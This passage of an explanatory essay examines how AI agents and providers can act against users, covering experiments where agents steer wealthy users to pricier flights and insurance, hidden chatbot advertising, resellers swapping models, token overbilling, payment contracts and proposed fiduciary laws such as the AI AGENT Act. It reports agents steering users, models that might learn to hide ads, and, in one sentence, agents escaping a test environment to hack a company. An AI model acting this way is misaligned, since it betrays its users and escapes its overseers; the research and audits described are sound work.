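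The AI agents tended to offer wealthy users insurance plans with lower deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurer does. Even the direction of this gap is questionable, because people with savings can most easily afford a high deductible in exchange for a lower premium.

The AI agents also used personal data mainly to recommend more expensive options. Compared with recommendations made without personal data, flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for struggling users. Insurance cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for struggling users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. This looks more like selling than personal service, but the recommendations made without personal data may already have been fairly cheap, leaving little room to go lower.

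Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation", meaning that the personal information that makes an AI agent useful also leads it to act against its user. They compare it to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. In adversarial delegation, the prices stay the same, but the customer's own AI agent picks the expensive option.

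The word "adversarial" is misleading in one respect, because no airline paid for a recommendation and the system prompt was neutral. Nobody set out to profit, so the steering was not exploitation. It was closer to the AI agent's misreading of a fare table, except that these errors consistently favour sellers of expensive tickets. The study does not establish what causes them. Models from different companies tended to steer the same invented users towards expensive options, possibly because they picked up similar assumptions about rich and poor people from similar training data. A ban on commissions would not remove those assumptions.

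The invented users were also unusually easy to tell apart, since each was either wealthy or struggling. The AI agents received only a single request, whereas real users can object to what an agent does, and real inboxes are messier. But an AI agent that remembers months of conversations would know far more about its user than it could learn from ten emails.

### Advertisements inside the answer and beside it

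*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues, tested whether people notice that an assistant is steering them. Some of the 179 participants used a chatbot without advertising, while others used one that worked advertisements into its answers, with or without a label. Participants found the advertisements hard to detect and gave higher ratings when there was no label, but considered the advertising manipulative once they learned about it. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) concludes that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

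The result is a problem for anyone who relies on labels or customer satisfaction. An operator that labels its advertisements may get worse ratings than a competitor that hides them. If the operator trains its model on user ratings, as OpenAI did before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it may teach the model to hide advertisements.

OpenAI places advertisements in ChatGPT outside the answer. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in January that they would appear at the bottom of responses. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began in the United States on 9 February for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By August, OpenAI had also launched advertising in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Users of the more expensive plans see no advertisements, and free users can turn them off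 if they accept fewer messages.

OpenAI promises to label every advertisement, to separate it visually from the answer and not to let it influence what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and those the user has responded to before. Advertisers learn only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics, such as health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18.

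If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT avoids the arrangement that Wu and colleagues tested, in which the model advising the user is also instructed to favour a sponsor. The promises cover ChatGPT, not the assistants that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Separating advertisements from answers also does not prevent an assistant with access to email from choosing more expensive flights for users it infers are rich, since that happened without any advertising.

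*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the marketing company Evertune found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses. Ads may be moving closer to the moment when the user reads the answer. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing an ad format that appears while ChatGPT processes a request, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026).

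Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who sees advertisements on ChatGPT by creating 91 simulated accounts to represent different kinds of users. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reported that the accounts of lower-income users were more likely to receive advertisements, and that most of the advertisements were for consumer goods. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa discussed the audit in October 2026 in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

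This result differs from those of the experiments, in which richer users usually got the worse deal. But the experiments measured what a model recommends in its answer, while the audit measured which accounts received an advertisement beside it. Users can ignore a labelled advertisement, though it takes up their attention. A recommendation for a $601 ticket is harder to dismiss when the user has asked for advice and believes it is impartial.

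The audit's findings on exposure do not show whether advertising affects the answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users cannot check this, because they have no access to the training data or to how OpenAI adjusts its models. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of advertising, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study were happiest with the advertising they could not see.

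Comparing the answers with the advertisements gives better evidence. *Ads inside AI* (2026), by the ad-blocking company Adblock Plus, found that ChatGPT sometimes recommends a competitor of the brand advertised below its answer. This suggests that sponsors do not dictate the answers, though it cannot rule out a small bias across many conversations. To detect such a bias, an auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and check whether it recommends that brand more often. The auditor would also need to track similar brands that did not advertise, because the model and other things change over the same weeks.

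## Paying AI providers so that cheating does not pay

Users of an AI service cannot see whether a sponsor influenced an answer, which model wrote it, or how much computing went into it. Many of them buy from a provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and charges for the output. The provider may be the model's developer or a reseller, and the user may be an individual or an organization such as a hospital or travel service. Most providers charge a fixed price per token, so one that secretly runs a cheaper model than the user ordered keeps the savings.

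Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a healthcare organisation that wants the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The provider could send some notes to a cheaper model, and the organisation would attribute any poor summaries to the randomness of language models. They propose paying for results, an old remedy in economics.

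### A bonus that makes the better model worth running

Suppose a user sends a provider difficult questions, and each correct answer is worth $20 to the user. The provider can run a strong model, which costs $4 per question and is right 90% of the time, or a weak one, which costs $1 and is right 50% of the time. The strong model's answers are worth $18 on average, so running it creates a net gain of $14 per question, compared with $9 for the weak model. The user cannot see which model the provider runs, and a wrong answer does not prove that it ran the weak one, because the strong model is also wrong 10% of the time.

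With a flat price, the provider earns the same income whichever model it runs, and it saves $3 per question by running the weak one. Raising the price does not change this. A user who understands this will assume that every answer comes from the weak model and will pay no more than $10 for it.

Now suppose the user pays a bonus, b, for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The provider expects to earn 0.9b − 4 with the strong model and 0.5b − 1 with the weak one. It will run the strong model if

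0.9b − 4 ≥ 0.5b − 1

This simplifies to 0.4b ≥ 3, so the smallest bonus that works is $7.50. At $7.50 the two models are equally profitable, and economists assume that the provider then does what the user prefers. In practice, the user could add a cent to break the tie. In general, the smallest bonus that works is the extra cost of the strong model divided by the difference in success rates.

The user expects to pay 0.9 × $7.50 = $6.75 per question. After its costs of $4, the provider keeps an agency rent of $2.75. The user gains $18 − $6.75 = $11.25. This is less than the $14 the user would gain if they could watch the provider and pay only its costs, but more than the $9 from buying the weak model at cost.

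The provider earns this rent because payments cannot be negative, an assumption that *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) calls limited liability. If payments could be negative, the user could pay $4.75 for a correct answer and charge the provider $2.75 for a wrong one. A provider running either model would just cover its costs, and the user would keep the full $14. But few providers are likely to agree to pay customers for wrong answers.

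A better test has much the same effect. Suppose the user finds a test, perhaps one that also checks the working, that the strong model still passes 90% of the time but the weak model only 30%. The bonus falls to 3 ÷ 0.6 = $5 and the rent to $0.50. The user gains $2.25 more per question than before, so the better test is worth buying if it costs less than that per question.

Noisy grading, by contrast, raises the bonus needed. If the grader misjudges one answer in five, the strong model passes 74% of the time and the weak one 50%, so the bonus has to be $12.50.

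| Arrangement | Expected payment | Provider's profit | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, fully observed, at cost | $4.00 | $0 | $14.00 |
| Better test, $5 bonus | $4.50 | $0.50 | $13.50 |
| Accurate grading, $7.50 bonus | $6.75 | $2.75 | $11.25 |
| Weak model at cost | $1.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
| Grader wrong 20% of the time, $12.50 bonus | $9.25 | $5.25 | $8.75 |

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen prove that a user can make up for noisy grading by paying more. But the last row shows that the extra payment may not be worth it, because with a grader this unreliable, the user does better to buy the weak model openly.

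The user also rarely knows the provider's costs. A user who knows only that the strong model costs at most $3.50 more than the weak one has to offer $8.75 to be safe. When Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for Meta's Llama models, this kind of uncertainty raised the payment by about 15% on two sets of programming problems. Payments were larger for the easier set because the models' pass rates were closer together, which made the best model harder to distinguish from the others.

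For open-ended conversation, they measured quality by GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10. The scheme with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic fee for most and extra for the best. Some optimal contracts are less sensible, and *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example in which the optimal contract pays less for a better result. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, warn that optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle, and turn to simpler ones that pay a fixed share of the value produced. The $7.50 bonus is a contract of this type, since it is 37.5% of the $20 that a correct answer is worth.

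### Evidence that some resellers swap models

Two audits in 2026 suggest that the danger is real, at least among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. The study found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also checked 24 of the resellers' models by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers, and 11 failed.

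*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers a single connection to many companies' models. Its classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service, but in only 13% and 35% of the answers from two gateways that claimed to offer GPT-5. Four gateways scored above 90%, so a gateway can evidently deliver the model it advertises.

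Neither audit proves fraud, because fingerprints identify models only with some probability and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an unstable service could also give worse answers. Both audits used the developers' own services as the baseline, so they provide no evidence that OpenAI or Google substitutes models. But if users had paid only for correct answers, the resellers of Gemini would have lost more than half their income from the medical questions, whatever the cause of the errors.

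### Billing by the token

A provider that runs the promised model can still overcharge by misreporting the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world and gets the answer "Damascus". The model may have written this as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), but the provider could bill for four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the user would see the same word.

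In their model, the provider sees the tokens that the AI generated and reports a list of tokens, which may be different but must spell out the same text. The user pays for the reported tokens and benefits only from the text. Leaving aside any cost of preparing the report, the provider's profit is

profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the actual tokens

When the price per token is fixed, a provider can earn more by reporting more tokens than the model generated, and its costs stay the same. Competition may make this worse, because a provider that inflates its counts can afford to advertise a lower price per token. Requiring providers to be more open about how the model generated the text did not by itself remove the incentive to overcharge.

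Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore looked for a pricing rule that would. They considered additive prices, in which the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, and proved that such a rule is incentive-compatible only if it charges by the character:

price of a text = sum, over every character, of (number of times it appears × its price)

If two ways of dividing a text into tokens had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive one. Every division must therefore have the same price, including the division into single characters, so the price of a text must equal the total price of its characters. A fixed price per token cannot meet this condition if some tokens are longer than one character, as they normally are.

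Charging per character instead of per token would make providers' profits less predictable, since their computing costs depend on the number of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest setting the price per character by multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. An answer of 1,000 tokens and 4,000 characters would earn one cent under either system. If 1,000 tokens produced only 2,000 characters in another language, the answer would earn half a cent, and a provider that spent 0.6 cents generating it would lose money.

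In tests on a small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the provider's original profit margin. The losses tended to come from answers in languages other than English, so providers might neglect people who speak those languages. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, which would be fairer, but this would not help with languages that share an alphabet.

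Charging by the character would also fix a pricing problem that occurs even when providers are honest. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found that models often write the same text with different tokens, especially outside English, so two users can pay different prices for identical answers. They solve this by making the model always divide a text into tokens in the standard way.

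Charging per character works only for text that the user can see. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that providers such as OpenAI hide a model's intermediate reasoning but charge for it, and that users cannot tell from the answer whether the count is false. A provider could charge only for the visible answer, but it would then bear the whole cost of the reasoning and could save money by cutting it short.

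### Checking the bill

Another approach is to keep the price per token and audit the bills. Lin and colleagues found that eight of the ten gateways they tested charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. One gateway billed correctly for GPT-4o but still charged more than four times what OpenAI's own service did for roughly the same work, because its published prices were higher.

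Checking the token counts themselves takes more information. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test in which a trusted auditor sends questions to a provider and estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write each answer. If the reported counts are consistently higher, the auditor concludes that the provider is misreporting. In experiments, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers and kept the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. The auditor needs to know how likely the model was to choose each token. Anyone can calculate this for an openly available model, but the developer of a closed model would have to share it.

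AI agents make billing harder to follow, because a single request can trigger many model calls through an intermediary. A bill might count one call twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and Zhu, 2026) proposes that providers issue a signed receipt for each call, so that the user can match every charge to work that a provider accepted. With receipts, the tested services ran at 94% to 107% of their normal throughput, so speed is not much of an objection. But providers would have to adopt the system, and those that overcharge have the least reason to do so.

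### Longer answers and more computing than the user needs

Neither an accurate count nor a price per character stops a provider from making answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this at 15 third-party providers in September 2026. Most of the providers sold OpenAI's GPT models. They sent each provider 20 questions twice, the second time with a request that encouraged a longer answer. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so a small increase is suspicious.

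Seven of the 15 providers showed this pattern. In controlled tests on four open models, the audit gave false alarms less than 2% of the time on average, far too rarely to account for seven. But Chen and colleagues caution that this does not prove intent, because they could not see how the providers had set up their services.

The alarms may also be due to the models rather than the resellers. The audit flagged none of the four providers selling GPT-4o mini but seven of the ten selling versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, and the newer models may react less to a request for length. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the resellers or the models are responsible.

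Providers can also gain by doing more work than the user would choose, without hiding anything. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, describe a provider whose model can give a quick answer, which costs the provider $0.25 and is right 70% of the time, or reason at length, which costs $1 and is right 90% of the time. The provider charges its costs plus 25%, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The quick answer leaves the user $1.09 better off and the slow one only $0.55. The provider earns 6 cents on the quick answer and 25 cents on the slow one, so it chooses the slow one, and the user stays because the only competitor is worse.

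In experiments with open models, this market produced up to 19% less total benefit than it could have. *Test-Time Compute Games* proposes an auction in which providers bid both a price and an expected quality. The user would get at least the value the second-best provider could offer, and the winner would have no reason to use too much computing. A bonus for correct answers would also solve the problem in the example. An answer certain to be correct is worth $2 to the user, so the user would never offer a bonus larger than that. Raising accuracy by 20 percentage points would then earn the provider at most 40 cents, while the extra computing would cost 75 cents.

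### When to pay for a second check

Checking answers costs money too. An automatic test may cost almost nothing, but a human expert can cost more than the answer itself. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (March 2026), Saig, Garbuz and colleagues studied contracts in which the user first sees the result of a cheap check and then decides whether to pay for a better one. The contract sets out in advance which results lead to a second check and how much the provider earns in each case.

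They calculated the best contract for a set of 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the most expensive. The cheap signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. For the costly signal, a person compared the answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4 Turbo, and an answer that won was worth $2 to the user. Under the best contract, the user checks only the short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that wins and $0.03 for any long answer. The contract favors short answers because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer was a sign of the better model. The user gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that did not adapt to answer length.

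In a second case, AI systems fixed software bugs. The user could run two tests on the fixes and then decide whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the other eight if the first two passed. When tests cost more, it was better to run them only if the first two both failed, and at even higher costs, to stop after two.

These gains were calculated from benchmark data, and no provider worked under the contracts. The $2 value was an assumption, and OpenAI's public prices stood in for its costs. The cost of checking can also cancel the whole gain. In one of the paper's examples, good work costs the provider $1 and is worth $2 to the user, but only a $1 inspection can distinguish it from bad work. The user gains nothing, although the work itself would have created $1 of value.

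Checking answers at random can save the user money. In the example with the $20 questions, a user could check one answer in ten and pay $75 if it is correct. The provider would have the same expected income as if it earned $7.50 for every correct answer, and the cost of checking would fall by 90%. Checking one answer in a thousand would save even more, but the provider would then have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $7,500 for a correct answer. Saig and colleagues regard such contracts as unrealistic and consider two restrictions that rule them out. One is that the user cannot commit in advance to how often to check. The other is that a check can only reduce the provider's pay, as when a closer look at some code reveals a fault. Random checks still sometimes save the user money under either restriction.

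### Who sets the terms and who marks the answers

Contract theory usually assumes that the principal writes the contract, but AI providers set their own prices. Saig and colleagues expect performance pay to appeal to large organisations that can negotiate and to providers that want to attract customers. More providers may have reason to adopt it than this suggests. The provider in the $20 example can charge wary users a flat price of at most $10 per answer, and earns $9 by running the weak model. If it charged only for correct answers, it could ask for nearly $20 each and earn almost $14 by running the strong one. A provider with few competitors would therefore gain from the change, but it would keep most of the benefit.

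Deciding who marks the answers is harder. A user who marks them can save $7.50 by calling a correct answer wrong, and a provider who marks them can earn $7.50 by calling a wrong answer correct. For software, the two sides can agree on a set of tests beforehand. For an essay or a medical summary, they might use another AI model as a judge, but the bonus would have to be larger to make up for the judge's errors. Providers would also learn to produce answers it scores highly, much as teachers paid by test scores teach to the test.

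Users cannot judge some work, such as advice about a pension or a divorce, by the time they have to pay for it. They then depend on the provider's reputation, which protects them better with a large developer than with an obscure reseller. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services, and four of the services have already closed. Artola Velasco and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough even for large companies, and point out that carmakers falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation.

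Performance pay can also be too expensive when a sponsor is paying the provider to act against the user. In the earlier example of a $40 commission that costs the user $60, suppose that a check would detect the steering half the time. If the user pays the travel service a bonus, b, whenever the check finds nothing wrong, the service earns at least as much by being honest only if b ≥ 0.5b + 40. The user would therefore have to offer $80 to avoid losing $60. Even if the check were free, it would have to catch at least two-thirds of cases for the bonus to cost no more than the loss it prevents. A penalty of slightly more than $80 for each detected case would deter the steering just as well and cost an honest service nothing, but a company that writes its own terms is unlikely to include one.

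## A legal duty of loyalty to the user

The law can impose a penalty for steering users, which a company would not write into its own terms. Lawyers, trustees and other fiduciaries (people or firms with a legal duty of loyalty) already face such rules, and several recent proposals would extend them to the companies behind AI agents.

### Loyalty without proof of harm

In agency law, an agent must put the principal's benefit first in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not secretly profit from its position, work for the other side of a deal or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. Agents owe a separate duty of care, which covers careless mistakes. An AI agent that misreads a table of fares raises a question of care, while one that puts the operator's partner airline first raises a question of loyalty.

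A breach of loyalty does not require harm. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a lawyer who uses information from a client's case to trade stocks. The client may lose nothing, but the lawyer has still breached the duty. A human travel agent also breaches it by recommending a hotel that the client would have chosen anyway and secretly collecting a commission. The agent would normally have to hand the commission over to the client, even if the client paid no more than usual.

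The client can rarely tell whether an agent's advice was good, which helps justify a rule that may seem harsh on an agent who advised well. To prove harm, the client would have to show which hotel an honest agent would have picked, and the agent holds most of the evidence. Kolt cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who traces the duty of loyalty to this unequal information. If agents could keep any commission that caused no provable loss, they would also have a reason to look for commissions whose effects were hard to trace.

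### Why the duty has to fall on companies

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems (pay, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale. Bonuses and fines don't affect the model itself. Someone who reads the log of an AI agent that books travel may not be able to tell why it skipped a fare, and may read the log only after the agent has made thousands of bookings. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to intervene.

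Kolt proposes three principles for designing and regulating AI agents. Inclusivity means considering the people an AI agent affects besides its user, including society at large. Visibility means that people can identify an AI agent, find out who runs it and follow what it does. Liability means deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

These doubts apply less to the companies behind the software, since a court can fine a company and a regulator can read its commission contracts. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the duty of loyalty to fall on developers and operators. They point out that software is not a legal person, so nobody could enforce a duty against it. Lange (2026) suggests in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that when two companies are involved, each should be responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for the goals it sets in training,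 and the travel service for its commission deals.

Courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a common-law agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions, and a traveller has no say in how a travel service ranks fares. The law also treats software as a tool of the person using it, so a traveller whose AI agent books an overpriced seat may have no agent in the legal sense. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that a statute or regulation must impose the duty.

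The law defines some fiduciary relationships in advance, such as trusteeship, but recognises others from how the parties deal with each other. Someone who undertakes to act in another person's interest can become a fiduciary if that person reasonably relies on the undertaking, even if a contract denies it. Lange argues that developers give such an undertaking when they design an assistant to seem attentive, constant and concerned for its user. On this argument, a general assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months, given it standing instructions and told it a lot about themselves.

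Lange mainly discusses what developers owe their users morally, but a court could adopt the same reasoning. It would work best for people who use AI companions or long-term advisers, and poorly for someone who uses an assistant to book a single flight. Each user would also have to prove the facts of their own relationship with the company, whereas a statute could settle the question for everyone.

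### What loyal companies would have to do

Genasci Smith and colleagues set out four obligations for developers and operators:

- They would disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the AI agent's decisions, such as referral fees or shared revenue.
- They would not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They would use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
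- They would get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The rule on steering is more lenient than ordinary agency law, because it seems to allow steering that does the user little harm. The disclosure rule partly makes up for this, since a secret commission would break it even if the recommendation was good.

The proposed duty would apply only while an AI agent acts with a user's authority, and only to the task in hand. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from a 1974 American law on workplace benefits, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would start with health care and finance, where companies already owe such duties to patients and clients.

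This leaves out assistants that only talk, though they may influence their users a great deal. Lange's account covers them. A company may train such an assistant to keep people using it, by rewarding long conversations, return visits or high ratings. Lange argues that this can create a conflict of interest even without a sponsor, because the company controls the assistant's behaviour and may gain from behaviour that does not help the user. If someone tells a companion chatbot that they ought to go to bed, a reply that keeps them talking for another hour improves the company's usage figures but leaves the user with less sleep.

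People ask assistants how to spend their time and whom to confide in, and a company that profits from more conversation has a stake in the answers. Every business wants its customers to come back. A restaurant that cooks well for this reason is not disloyal, and high ratings for an assistant may simply mean that it was useful. But diners can judge a meal for themselves, and they don't ask the restaurant how often they should eat out.

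Lange applies to developers the three ways fiduciary law offers to deal with a conflict of interest: eliminate it, neutralise it or cease to act. To eliminate the conflict, for instance, a developer could stop rewarding time spent in conversation. To neutralise it, the developer could keep that reward but let staff with no stake in growth decide how the assistant treats tired or distressed users. If neither worked, it would have to withdraw the product. In Lange's view, a company can breach its duties even if no user is worse off. Under a law based on this view, a regulator could act on training records without waiting for evidence of harm.

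### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the US Senate, S. 5051, would turn some of these ideas into law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July. The details that follow come from the draft. The introduced text is probably similar, since its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists 25 pages and the same federal statutes as the draft.

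People would gain the right to appoint an AI agent to act for them on any large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The platform would have to give the AI agent access on the same terms as the user. This would affect competition between platforms and independent AI agents, but the right also comes with duties. An AI agent appointed in this way would have to:

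- protect the privacy and security of the user's data;
- avoid benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing the user foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- keep the user's data out of advertising, profiling, sale and other secondary commercial uses;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
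- get specific permission before passing its authority to another company's AI system.

No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties. The company offering the AI agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which could revoke its registration for violations. Independent bodies could certify AI agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified AI agent complied unless evidence showed otherwise.

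*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, describes the bill as giving AI agents "a duty of loyalty to their user". The June draft does not use the word "loyalty", and its duties differ from those in agency law, as the table shows.

| Case | Human agent under agency law | Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret commission on a hotel as good and cheap as any other | Breach | Breach, because it was secret | Probably no breach |
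| A secret commission on a seat that costs $60 more than an equivalent one | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Using a client's data for advertising with informed consent | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
| A $601 seat for a user who asked for the cheapest, with no commission | Breach of the duty to follow instructions | Outside the four obligations | Breach |

The first case probably escapes the draft because its rule against self-dealing applies only when there is a detriment to the user, and the draft doesn't require companies to disclose commissions. The draft also doesn't explain how to measure a detriment. An AI agent that books an overpriced seat may still leave its user better off than having no AI agent, and a company would argue that this is the right comparison, not one with an honest AI agent. Agency law avoids the problem by forbidding secret profits whatever their effect.

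Warner's draft also places the duties on the AI agent, which it defines as software, and forbids conduct that benefits the AI agent. The ban may therefore not cover a commission, which benefits the company. The company would have to take "reasonable measures" to make its AI agents comply and would be held responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so a single disloyal booking might have no consequences. Wording that named the company directly would fix both problems.

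The draft bill also leaves open who pays for mistakes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The bill would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing losses to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by AI agents. But it doesn't divide a loss like this one between the user, the hotel and the companies involved.

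The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it appears to have stayed. Warner is the only sponsor on the July record. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it. To promote the bill, Warner cited a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A duty of loyalty to users would have done little to prevent this, because no user had appointed those agents. A separate proposal addresses such attacks more directly. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for legislation making technology firms liable for them, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

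### Whether disclosure would be enough

A milder law could require companies only to disclose their conflicts of interest. This would be cheaper and would still let users choose a free service that earns commissions on its recommendations. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements already call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility, though how the agency will apply them to AI agents is unclear. Disclosure can also weaken sellers' incentive to pay advisers for biased advice, since they gain less from doing so when customers are wary, as in Inderst and Ottaviani's analysis.

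Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to switch to. AI agents make this harder because a user may let one act without asking for approval, and may never see the options it rejected. The brief includes no experiments to support this, but participants in the tests of advertising inside chatbot answers had trouble noticing the advertisements, which is consistent with the argument.

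A second AI agent could read every disclosure and warn the user about the important ones. But it would learn little about a particular booking from a general notice that a service earns commissions. A useful notice would have to be specific, such as "We earn $40 on this seat, and a similar one costs $60 less." To write this, a company would have to find the cheaper seat and tell the user about it, which is most of what loyalty requires.

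### Companies that also answer to shareholders

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than AI agents. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat online services as "information fiduciaries". Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain compared the services' duties to those of doctors and lawyers, as Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. The services would have to keep users' data safe and act in users' best interests.

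Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe a duty of loyalty to its shareholders. If a social network earns its money from targeted advertising, and its users would be better off seeing less of it, the directors cannot be fully loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen also found the comparison with doctors misleading, since doctors do not usually earn their income from a business that works against their patients' interests.

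The usual answer is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute forbids steering, shareholders have no claim to the money that steering would have earned. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which sometimes override their duties to shareholders.

This settles the legal conflict but leaves the commercial motive in place. A company that would earn more by steering users will interpret a general duty to serve them as narrowly as it can. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer specific bans, such as one on secret commissions, to a broad duty to act in the user's interests. Whether an airline paid a company is much harder to dispute than what is best for its users, which the company can argue about for years.

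### Proving a breach that nobody sees

A traveller who loses $60 to steering will probably never find out, and few who did would sue over $60. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think private lawsuits would not be enough, even if a statute allowed them. The June draft lets users complain to the FTC but does not let them sue.

Large penalties can make up for rare detection. If a service earns $40 from each steered booking and the FTC catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $4,000 for each one caught. Warner's draft would have the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation, and the agency can already seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of its rules. Steering would still be unprofitable if a court awarded a tenth of that amount.

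But the FTC would first have to recognise the steering. Goodman notes that current AI systems do not reliably explain their own decisions, so a record of what an AI agent did may not show why. An honest mistake about what the user wanted can also look just like self-dealing. Suppose an AI agent picks a $240 hotel near a conference over a $180 one across town. It may have inferred that the user would want a short walk, or the operator may have instructed it to favour that hotel.

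A ban on secret commissions makes the investigator's job easier, because contracts and bank statements can prove a payment regardless of how the AI agent reasoned. Payment records would not show that a company favours its own products, but an investigator could also repeat the bookings. The investigator can give the agent the same request a thousand times with the operator's instructions and a thousand times without them, and the agent, unlike a human adviser, would not remember the earlier requests. If the partner hotel's share of bookings fell from 60% to 35% without the instructions, honest guesses about users' preferences could not easily explain the difference. For this test, the company would have to keep old versions of the model and its instructions, which the draft does not clearly require.

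Certification would help only if the certifiers were independent. The draft excludes any body that earns most of its revenue from a single AI agent company or large platform. A body that earned 20% from each of five such companies would qualify, though it would have a financial incentive not to offend any of them. Its certificates would make a breach harder to prove, because the FTC would have to overcome the presumption that a certified AI agent complied.

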